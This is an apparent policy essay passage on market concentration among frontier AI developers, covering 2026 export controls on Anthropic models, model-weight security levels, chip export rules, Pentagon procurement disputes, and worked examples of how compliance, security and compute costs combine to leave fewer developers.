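The app market is a poor guide to how regulation affects frontier developers. A student could launch an app for almost nothing, so a few thousand euros in legal fees was enough to prevent a launch. A frontier developer already needs billions of dollars for training. The figures on apps are more relevant to small companies that adapt other developers' models, if the law imposes the same duties on those companies as on frontier developers.

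Banking is also a distant comparison. A rule that raises the annual loss of small banks from 6% to 8% still leaves thousands of competitors. In a market with three equal developers, the exit of one raises the HHI from 3,333 to 5,000. An average effect estimated from thousands of firms can't predict whether that one developer leaves.

The drug industry is the closest match to frontier AI, because drug companies also spend heavily on research before they know whether a product will succeed, and safety tests add cost and delay. But the FDA must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, whereas most AI laws passed so far require disclosure and audits. If governments moved towards requiring approval before release, Thomas's results would become much more relevant. Delay could do more harm in AI than in medicine, since a patent protects a drug for years after approval, while a leading model may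 face an equal within months.

AI customers may also behave as websites did after the GDPR. In the first weeks, websites chose to drop smaller suppliers and keep the biggest. A business that has to document the risk of every AI model it uses might do the same. Exempting new developers from the law's duties would not prevent this, because the customer would still have to document the risk. The effect on websites mostly faded within months, however, and AI customers may return to smaller developers once they know how strictly regulators enforce the rules.

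Equal access, one of the rules that opened markets, would be hard to apply to computing power. A telephone exchange can connect a competitor's calls at little cost to its owner, but a chip that is training one developer's model can't train another's at the same time. During a shortage, forced access would give one developer computing power by taking it from another. A rule like number portability would do little for businesses that can already send requests to several models, though it might help people whose chatbot holds years of their conversations.

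The generic-drug rule is easier to adapt. A company that builds on an open-weight model could rely on the original model's safety tests and test only its own changes. This would work less well for AI than for medicines, because a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, while even a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards. It would also do little for a newcomer that trains a frontier model from scratch, since there would be no earlier tests of that model to rely on.

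## How national-security restrictions narrow the field

No general American law requires a developer to get government approval before it releases an AI model. In June 2026, officials nevertheless used export rules to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks. National-security policy can affect the number of developers in four ways:

- A government can control who may use a model, which reduces its developer's sales.
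- It can require strong protection for a model's weights, which adds to the fixed cost of developing one.
- It can restrict exports of chips and foreign employees' access to technology, which makes both harder to use.
- As a buyer, it can favour developers that pass its vetting and exclude others.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. Business Standard reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

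Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. It kept selling its other models.

The government acted after a partner found a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that CNN identified the partner as Amazon, an Anthropic investor. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

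Anthropic disputed this the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as narrow and said it had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a weakness like this one, no frontier developer could release a new model.

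The legal basis was also new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, usually of chips or chipmaking equipment to named Chinese buyers. The department had never used such a letter to cover all foreigners anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

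The models came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day. By then it had promised to give the government its frontier models for testing before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score weaknesses in safeguards, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

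### OpenAI's limited release

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said they made the request because the model had abilities like those of Mythos.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. It had expected to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Automated Home gives 9 July as the date of general release, so the restriction lasted about 13 days.

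OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but said, according to CNA, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

When a government picks a model's first customers, it can also give them an advantage over their rivals. A security company on the list could use Mythos to look for flaws while its rivals waited. Officials who want to protect critical infrastructure will naturally start with the organisations that run it, most of which are large. A small developer that sells to small firms might have no customers on the list.

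Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended through informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

### What a smaller developer would have lost

Anthropic lost almost 19 days of sales of its best models. If competitors take four to seven months to match a new model, those days are 9% to 16% of the time in which Anthropic could charge extra for it. The company still had older models to sell, and investors had valued it at $965 billion the month before.

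Suppose a start-up has only one model, $60 million in the bank, monthly costs of $30 million and monthly sales of $10 million. It can last three months without new funding. A 19-day suspension would cost it about $6 million in sales and shorten that time by less than ten days. It would probably survive, unless its customers moved elsewhere and did not return.

But nobody knew on 12 June that the suspension would last 19 days. With no sales, the start-up would run out of money in two months, and few investors would invest more while the order was in force. An established developer can borrow or raise money to get through, so not knowing how long a suspension will last hurts a newcomer more than the suspension itself does.

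A newcomer would also find it harder to negotiate, because a company of 50 people may not know which officials to call. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials three days after the order. Altman met White House officials about GPT-5.6 in early June and spoke to Lutnick two days before the launch.

Small developers have one advantage, which is that they can check their users' nationality more easily. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls for this. Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of users, had to suspend access for everyone, but a developer with 40 business customers could ask each for a list of authorised users and keep serving the Americans.

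Officials restricted only the leading developers, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that national-security restrictions narrow the field. Smaller developers kept selling throughout June, and anyone who lost access to Fable could use the open-weight GLM-5.2, which was available by 17 June. But such restrictions make frontier development less attractive, and a newcomer that reaches the frontier will face them with less money than Anthropic had.

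### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the result of billions of dollars of training in one file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal them, from bribing an employee to breaking into a data centre. They proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

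| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

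The lower levels need little more than good ordinary security. The higher ones require a developer to keep the weights on a few closely watched systems, limit how many employees can reach them, screen those employees, and encrypt the weights even while the chips are using them. At level 5, the weights would sit on networks almost completely cut off from the outside world. Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could do this yet and that doing so would take years of work with national-security agencies.

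Developers have adopted some of these measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls for the model's weights, including a requirement that a second person approve sensitive access. Anthropic aimed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers but not the most capable governments, so its target was well below level 5.

One of those controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If it generates 100,000 tokens a second for customers, at four bytes each, a thief who hid a copy of the weights in a tenth of that traffic would need about 290 days. At a developer with a hundred times the traffic, the theft would take under three days. The control therefore works better for a small developer, which has less legitimate traffic to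 hide a theft in.

Most other security measures favour large developers. A secure building, a team that looks for insider threats and round-the-clock monitoring cost about the same however many customers the model has. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market, an extra cost of just over $1.1 billion a year per developer reduced the number of developers from three to two. There seem to be no reliable public estimates of what levels 4 and 5 would cost, but an isolated data centre and specially designed hardware could plausibly cost that much, while an annual audit could not.

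Security also slows research. If it made researchers and chips 5% less productive, OpenAI would waste about $1.25 billion of the roughly $25 billion it is spending on research and training compute in 2026. That loss grows with the research budget, so it does not particularly disadvantage small developers.

A newcomer can avoid some of the fixed cost by renting secure capacity from a cloud company, which spreads the expense over many customers. But the newcomer then depends more on that company, because fewer data centres would meet the security standard.

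If a binding security standard required developers to protect the weights of every model above some level of ability from theft, nobody could legally release an open-weight model that capable. No American law requires this as of December 2026. Such a law would remove the leading developers' cheapest competitors on the newest tasks, even if it didn't mention open weights.

### Chips and foreign staff

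The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H800, to comply, and the government restricted that too a year later. But in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries' data centres, according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

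These controls weaken the trailing developers that do most to keep prices down. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The controls may slightly help American newcomers, since Nvidia can sell other buyers the chips it cannot sell in China.

Critics argue that the controls create new rivals. Chinese developers that cannot buy enough chips have a reason to train more efficiently, and those that cannot buy from Nvidia buy instead from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Both effects are plausible. A protected home market should help Huawei, which would eventually make the world chip market less concentrated. The effect on efficiency is harder to establish, because every developer gains from using fewer chips and nobody knows how DeepSeek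 would have done with more. Until Huawei can supply enough good chips, though, the controls probably reduce the number of developers that can reach the frontier.

The restrictions can also affect developers outside both countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped about 120 countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about two years, unless a buyer had special authorisation. SpaceXAI alone was using about twelve times that amount at the end of 2025, so a developer in India or Poland could hardly have reached the frontier at home under the cap. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

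Export rules can also restrict which staff may work with controlled technology. American law treats sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. This could affect many people at AI developers. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become American citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover.

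In June 2026 Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to Fable and Mythos along with everyone else, and two weeks later Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos restriction. A large developer can move such employees to other projects, but if four of a start-up's ten engineers lose access to its only model, they have nothing else to work on.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its work because of a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic agreed except for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that if it did not give way, he might either use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security or label it a risk to the military's supply chain, two steps that are hard to reconcile. According to Mondaq's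 *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, he chose the label, under two separate laws.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government's supply-chain designation of Anthropic, made under two laws, was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation under one law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks.

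A US federal court has ruled that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies can still buy it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the ruling, and contractors relying on Claude were still exposed to legal risk in November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

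The direct loss to Anthropic is small, because its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million in total, about 0.3% of annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports the company's warning that the wider damage could run to billions of dollars, because contractors that must keep Claude out of defence work may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere. But Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the second quarter, just after the designation. A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors would probably have gone out of business.

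In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, having had no plan to rely on a single supplier. Having several suppliers also made it easier to exclude one. But all four were already among the leading AI developers. Classified work is especially hard for newcomers to win because it requires a security clearance, and a company can only get one if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it.

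### Voluntary vetting and the White House accord

In June Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary programme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Newcomers therefore have to guess what officials expect.

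On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

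The accord excludes nobody from the market, but it could still affect newcomers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Six of the largest technology companies will probably choose practices that suit companies of their size. Like embedded evaluators, those practices would make it harder to enter the market if government buyers asked every supplier to follow them.

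### Restrictions on Chinese and open-weight models

American officials have discussed many measures to discourage the use of Chinese models, most of which have open weights. In early December 2026, few of those measures were in force.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek's products from civilian federal agencies | Ordered in October |
| Putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would require a licence to deal with them | Considered in 2025; none listed by mid-October 2026 |
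| Making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | Recommended on 20 November by the Republican chairmen of two House committees |
| Promoting American open-weight models | Bill advanced in Congress in September |

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, calls the overall approach differentiated, combining technical defences, limited restrictions and support for American alternatives. The disclosure plan fits this description. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials want to discourage companies from using Chinese AI without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing.

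A ban limited to government systems and critical infrastructure would leave most of the market open. A general ban would damage competition more than any of the June restrictions, because it would remove the cheapest alternatives to American models. Chinese models were the four most used on OpenRouter in the month to 18 November. The congressional investigators themselves concluded that no American open-weight model matches Chinese models on both price and performance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

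American companies also build products on these models. Cursor based its coding model on one from Moonshot AI and uses it to compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. After a ban, Cursor could turn to its new owner, SpaceX, for a replacement. An independent start-up would have to use a weaker American open-weight model or rent a competitor's model.

The bill to promote American open-weight models would tend to widen the field. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that it would also publicise the risks of Chinese models. If the bill led to good American alternatives, Congress could restrict Chinese models with much less harm to competition.

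### The defence mergers of the 1990s

American arms makers offer a precedent for an industry shrinking to a few firms with the government's knowledge. In 1993, after the Cold War, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told the heads of the largest contractors at a Pentagon dinner that budgets would fall and that the government would let some of their companies disappear. The executives called the dinner the Last Supper. By the Pentagon's count in 2022, the number of large aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s, and tactical missile makers from 13 to three.

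Falling demand explains part of this. Spending on weapons and equipment dropped by roughly two thirds between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. By the square-root formula, the market could then support about 42% fewer firms, but the number of missile makers fell by 77%. The rising cost of designing each new weapon probably explains some of the difference.

Government encouragement also explains some of the consolidation. From 1993, the Pentagon let merging contractors charge part of the cost of combining their businesses to government contracts if the merger was expected to produce savings. But in 1998 it backed the Justice Department's lawsuit against Lockheed Martin's purchase of Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal. The Pentagon encouraged mergers deliberately, but the industry probably ended up with fewer firms than anyone had planned.

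A later merger reduced two competitors to one. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission allowed Boeing and Lockheed Martin to combine their rocket businesses into United Launch Alliance, after the Defense Department argued that the benefits to national security outweighed the loss of competition. The new company had almost no competition for large military launches until the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in 2015. SpaceX could wait for certification because it also earned money launching commercial satellites and carrying cargo for NASA.

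AI differs from both cases in its customers. The Pentagon was almost the only buyer of American missiles, so its budget and preferences largely determined how many makers survived. The Pentagon buys a tiny part of what AI developers sell, and total demand is growing fast. The precedent would become more relevant if governments became the main buyers of the most capable models, or the only buyers permitted.

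### One developer in a country or one in the world

National-security restrictions could leave one developer in each country without creating a world monopoly. Suppose there are three American and four Chinese developers, all the same size. If everyone could buy from all seven, the HHI would be about 1,430, too low for the market to count as highly concentrated. If customers could buy only from developers in their own country, the HHI would be 3,333 in the United States and 2,500 in China, with the same seven developers.

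The American and Chinese markets are already partly separate. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also stopped selling to companies elsewhere that are mostly Chinese-owned. Americans can still use Chinese models, so a general ban on those models would reduce American buyers' choices much more than Chinese buyers'.

Rivalry between governments makes a single worldwide developer less likely. China and the United States both consider frontier AI important to their security, and neither is likely to rely on the other's companies for it. Each therefore has a reason to keep at least one developer of its own at or near the frontier, even at a loss. But one is enough to avoid depending on the other country, so rivalry does much less to guarantee competition within either.

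Customers outside the United States and China could end up with more choice than anyone else, or with less. If the American and Chinese governments both want influence abroad, a hospital in Brazil can bargain with suppliers from each country. But foreign users of Fable lost their access in June because of an order in which they had no say. A country that wants to avoid that risk can use open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely, or fund its own developer. A new national developer would add a competitor to the world market, though probably one some way behind the frontier.

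## How the pressures could reinforce one another

Neither compliance costs nor security restrictions seem strong enough by themselves to leave a single frontier developer. The argument therefore depends on its sixth premise, that the pressures compound. Separate costs could add up until a market that could support three developers can support only one. One pressure could also make another worse, as when a safety test uses chips that are already scarce.

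### What each group has reason to choose

Lenders want their money back even if AI disappoints, so they prefer borrowers with other income. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose only strong income came from AI data centres, according to Sözcü's *Yapay zeka balonunda büyük temizlik* (2026), a Turkish news report. His own SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion for Nvidia processors, helped by its satellite and rocket revenue. Musk was talking about his competitors, but other evidence supports his claim. Parekh reports that AI companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. According to Waters's *The Pump Before the Dump* (2026), banks preparing a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave in November relied on its contract with Meta, while CoreWeave's own bonds yielded about 18%. Annual interest on $5 billion is $900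 million at that rate, compared with $300 million at 6%, a hypothetical rate for a safer borrower. This evidence mostly concerns cloud companies, but lenders would have the same doubts about a start-up developer that loses money.

Cloud companies have reason to back developers that will rent a great deal of capacity for years. The rent becomes revenue for the investor, and accounting rules let the investor count a rise in the value of its stake as income. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the stake Amazon holds in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings for the first quarter of 2026. Few small developers could offer a cloud company anything similar. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists about $657 billion of infrastructure deals, including $498 billion that it can't cancel, according to Common Dreams' *Will the AI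 Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*

Business customers want a supplier that will still exist next year. Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* reports that Mark McDonald of the research firm Gartner advises companies to find out how indebted their suppliers of AI computing are, which favours large suppliers. Other experts in the article tell customers to keep their work easy to move, which helps small suppliers. The number of customers spending over $100,000 with Anthropic grew nearly eightfold in nine months, according to an investor's post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Stocks Extend Neocloud Selloff As Anthropic IPO Rally Fades*. These customers chose a leading developer, though perhaps for its models rather than its size.

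Regulators know most about the practices of existing developers, so they tend to start from those. The think tank CSIS found that the state laws that passed mostly require what the leading developers already do. Antitrust officials face a harder choice when a large company licenses a struggling start-up's technology and hires its staff, because the start-up might fail if they block the deal. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) lists several such deals, including Google's $2.4 billion purchase of the coding start-up Windsurf's assets and talent. American officials are investigating some of these deals.

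Security officials find it easier to work with a few organisations they already know, and the restrictions of June 2026 let officials choose a model's first customers. But those restrictions applied only to the leading developers.

Developers reserve chips before they need them and cut prices to keep customers. By the summer of 2026, the largest developers were offering discounts of up to 75%, according to Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*. Even a developer with no hope of dominating the market may have to match its rivals' prices.

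### Adding up the costs

An example with invented figures shows how these choices can combine. It uses the earlier formula n = √(S/F), rounded down, where S is customers' yearly spending and F is each developer's yearly fixed cost.

| Step | S | F | √(S/F) | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 billion | $10 billion | 3.16 | 3 |
| Compliance costs each developer $1 billion | $100 billion | $11 billion | 3.02 | 3 |
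| Security costs each another $2 billion | $100 billion | $13 billion | 2.77 | 2 |
| Export limits remove 30% of sales | $70 billion | $13 billion | 2.32 | 2 |
| Scarce compute costs each another $5 billion | $70 billion | $18 billion | 1.97 | 1 |

If compute were the only change from the starting point, two developers would remain. The security cost or the export limits alone would also leave two, and the compliance cost alone would leave three. Compute seems to be the cause because the second developer leaves at the step where compute changes.

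However, a monopoly requires all four steps. If the government dropped the compliance rules and nothing else changed, F would be $17 billion and two developers would survive. Removing any one of the other three steps instead would also leave two developers.

The order of the steps therefore affects which one people blame. Compliance looks harmless in the table because it comes first. If it had come last, it would have reduced the number of developers from two to one. Each agency, if it studied only its own rule, could reasonably conclude that the rule did little harm.

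The result is also close, because two developers would each have $17.5 billion a year to cover fixed costs of $18 billion. A parent company willing to lose $0.5 billion a year could keep its developer going, so the developer that leaves is more likely to be independent.

### When the example fails

The formula gives a monopoly only if F is more than a quarter of S. The example barely meets that condition, and small changes reverse the result:

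| Change to the example | S | F | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute adds $4 billion instead of $5 billion | $70 billion | $17 billion | 2 |
| Export limits remove 25% of sales instead of 30% | $75 billion | $18 billion | 2 |
| Developers cut their original $10 billion budgets by 30% when sales fall | $70 billion | $15 billion | 2 |
| Customers spend $250 billion before the export limits | $175 billion | $18 billion | 3 |
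| Export limits remove half of sales and compute adds $8 billion | $50 billion | $21 billion | 1 |

Budget cuts deserve the most attention because the example treats the original $10 billion as a fixed requirement, while in Sutton's theory developers choose much of that spending. If they spend less when their market shrinks, part of the pressure disappears. But they can do this only if their rivals also spend less, which is unlikely while any of them can still raise money.

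In the last row, dropping the compliance rules, the security rules or the extra cost of compute would still leave a monopoly. Only restoring the lost exports would bring back a second developer. Removing a rule helps competition only when the market is close to a threshold. The estimates based on 2026 accounts left room for one to three developers, but they are too rough to show how close the market is to a threshold.

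### How one pressure changes another

In the example the pressures only add up. In practice, some also interact.

Safety rules can increase the demand for compute. Tests required before release might use $100 million worth of chips, a fixed cost that rises when chips become more expensive. During a shortage, a small developer may have to interrupt its training to run the tests.

Money and computing power can depend on each other. In November Nvidia tightened the terms of its $32 billion of agreements with specialist AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds. Its commitments now take effect only once those companies have secured financing, according to Waters. If lenders want Nvidia's support before they lend, a weak neocloud may get neither the loan nor the support. Developers that hoped to rent computing power from it would then lose a possible supplier.

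A security rule that prevents the release of open-weight models would remove cheap rivals, but some of their customers would then buy from frontier developers. If their spending added $10 billion to the $70 billion in the example, a second frontier developer could survive, though the market as a whole would be less competitive.

A shrinking field might also lead to stricter security. The fewer developers a country has, the more it loses if one of them has its model stolen or its data centres sabotaged, so officials have more reason to require costly protection. This is plausible, but there is no clear example of it yet.

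Other links work against concentration. When a developer closes, its customers, engineers and rented chips become available to others. High profits also attract competitors, which can build too much capacity and bring prices down, as Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* observes. Compute may already be getting cheaper. SpaceX cut the rental price of Nvidia's newest chips by as much as 35% in November 2026, according to a research note relayed by Waters. Cutting the extra $5 billion in the example by 35% would be enough to keep a second developer.

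### If AI investment falls

A fall in investment could concentrate the industry much faster than any of these costs could. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those that hit the American railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896 (Fortune, 2026). At the peak, in the early 1870s, it took up nearly 5% of the country's output. Railroads had borrowed heavily to build new lines, and many went bankrupt when they offered more bonds than investors wanted to buy (EconoFact). After another crash in 1893, bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt lines into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the country's track.

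Congress created a railroad regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887, six years before the crash of 1893. The commission did not prevent the consolidation because it had no power over mergers until 1920.

The AI boom may be larger than the railroad boom. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* reports an estimate that American spending on AI data centres from 2025 to 2032 will average 3.63% of the country's output, compared with 2.24% for the railroads from 1870 to 1890. Most of that spending has yet to happen, and a bust would reduce it. Fortune explains that investors had felt safe because the profits of large technology companies paid for much of the boom. But by the third quarter of 2026, most of those companies were spending more than their operations brought in.

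The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in the week of Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard thinks a full bust could destroy $20 trillion of wealth but expects only a mild American downturn. But Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, thinks a recession would be almost certain and the recovery slow.

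The number of developers depends less on the size of the recession than on who can still raise money. OpenAI needs outside funding because of its heavy losses. Anthropic is closer to breaking even, but it has $498 billion of deals it can't cancel, more than seven years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Not Boring describes a scenario in which slower growth forces Anthropic to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple.

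A sale to Apple would end Anthropic's independence but wouldn't necessarily remove a frontier model from the market. If Google bought Anthropic, it might have little reason to keep developing both Claude and Gemini. If a company is about to fail and has no buyer that would harm competition less, American merger guidelines can allow a purchase that would otherwise be illegal. In a bust, more companies would qualify, and the possible buyers would mostly be the largest companies.

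Neoclouds are more exposed than the leading developers. According to Kulp, the data company Credit Benchmark puts a neocloud's chance of defaulting within a year at 4.8%, while Gartner predicts that four in five could fail or be acquired by 2030. At a steady 4.8% a year, only about 18% would default in four years, so Gartner's forecast implies either much worse conditions or many takeovers. McDonald notes that the chips and data centres would still exist and probably be sold at lower prices. That would help newcomers if they could buy or rent the chips, but not if hyperscalers bought them for their own use.

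Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that an AI bust would probably not spread the technology's benefits as widely as earlier busts did. It suggests open-weight models as a possible exception, since they could remain useful after their developers failed.

A crash could also make competition policy stricter. Asad Ramzanali, who leads AI and technology policy at Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, calls a crash an opportunity for reform and wants lawmakers to prepare their response in advance (interview in Hendrix, 2026, *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*). Sharma recommends making the large companies unwind their stakes in one another now, so that one failure would not spread through all of them. But during a crash, a government worried about jobs and pensions might find it easier to approve a rescue by a large company.

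### Four possible markets

Gahntz traces each of his four scenarios to different conditions:

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Conditions that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Training and running costs fall sharply, and more companies catch up |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Leading models differ little, but only very rich companies can produce them |
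| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | General models converge, while private data and close ties to an industry create lasting leads in particular fields |
| Big AI | No | High | Scaling keeps working, and each generation needs more compute, private data and money |

Compliance, security and scarce compute all raise the capital needed to develop frontier AI. Limits on open-weight models also make it harder to replace a leading model. Together, these pressures push the market towards a few large developers.

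But a monopoly could be more likely under Brent Crude AI, because a price war between identical models may leave only one developer able to recover its fixed costs. Oil producers partly avoid such wars because each can pump only a limited amount. Chip scarcity gives AI developers similar protection, but they would lose it if chips became plentiful.

The 2026 accounts point to Brent Crude AI or Big AI on capital. It is harder to judge how interchangeable models will become. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) acknowledges that open-weight models are closing the gap and that customers of some services can switch with almost no effort. It still expects the leading developers to keep their advantage because they learn from their users, have experience in training and get discounts on large amounts of compute. It bases this partly on Anthropic's operating profit in the first half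 of 2026, but Anthropic lost money again in the third quarter.

Specialized Frontiers would need a way for customers to find specialised models. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) write that most people now send every question to one general model. They propose software that rates many models and sends each question to the most suitable one, so that a small company with an excellent legal model could win legal work without a famous chatbot. Several of them work for Martian, which builds such software. Their plan would help specialists more than it would help a new company trying to match the best general models.

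Gahntz expects the suppliers of chips and computing power to do well in all four scenarios. The policies he thinks would help in nearly every case include making it easier to switch cloud companies and using government purchases to support alternatives.

### Why some people might accept fewer developers

Someone who worries about a catastrophic accident might welcome fewer developers. Quirke and colleagues oppose concentration, but they accept that competition gives developers a reason to test less and report fewer risks so they can release sooner.

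*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which people act out possible AI futures. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The evidence is the facilitators' experience of these sessions, and players who risk nothing may race more readily than real executives or ministers.

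Fewer developers are also easier to supervise. A government with 60 specialists could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only six to each of ten. Developers that wanted to slow down together would have fewer promises to check as well. Each would have to trust every other, which means three pairs among three developers but 45 among ten.

Developers may race just as hard when there are fewer of them. Two that are almost level may race harder than ten that are far apart, because each can expect to win by moving slightly faster. The lead changed often in 2026, which suggests that a few developers can race hard. Even if only one American developer remained, it would still have Chinese rivals.

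Some people also expect large firms to innovate faster. AEI points to hard drives and cloud computing, where mergers often coincided with more research spending or better results. These cases are weak evidence that a monopoly would innovate faster, since a merger can combine useful skills and still leave several competitors.

### What a smaller field would cost

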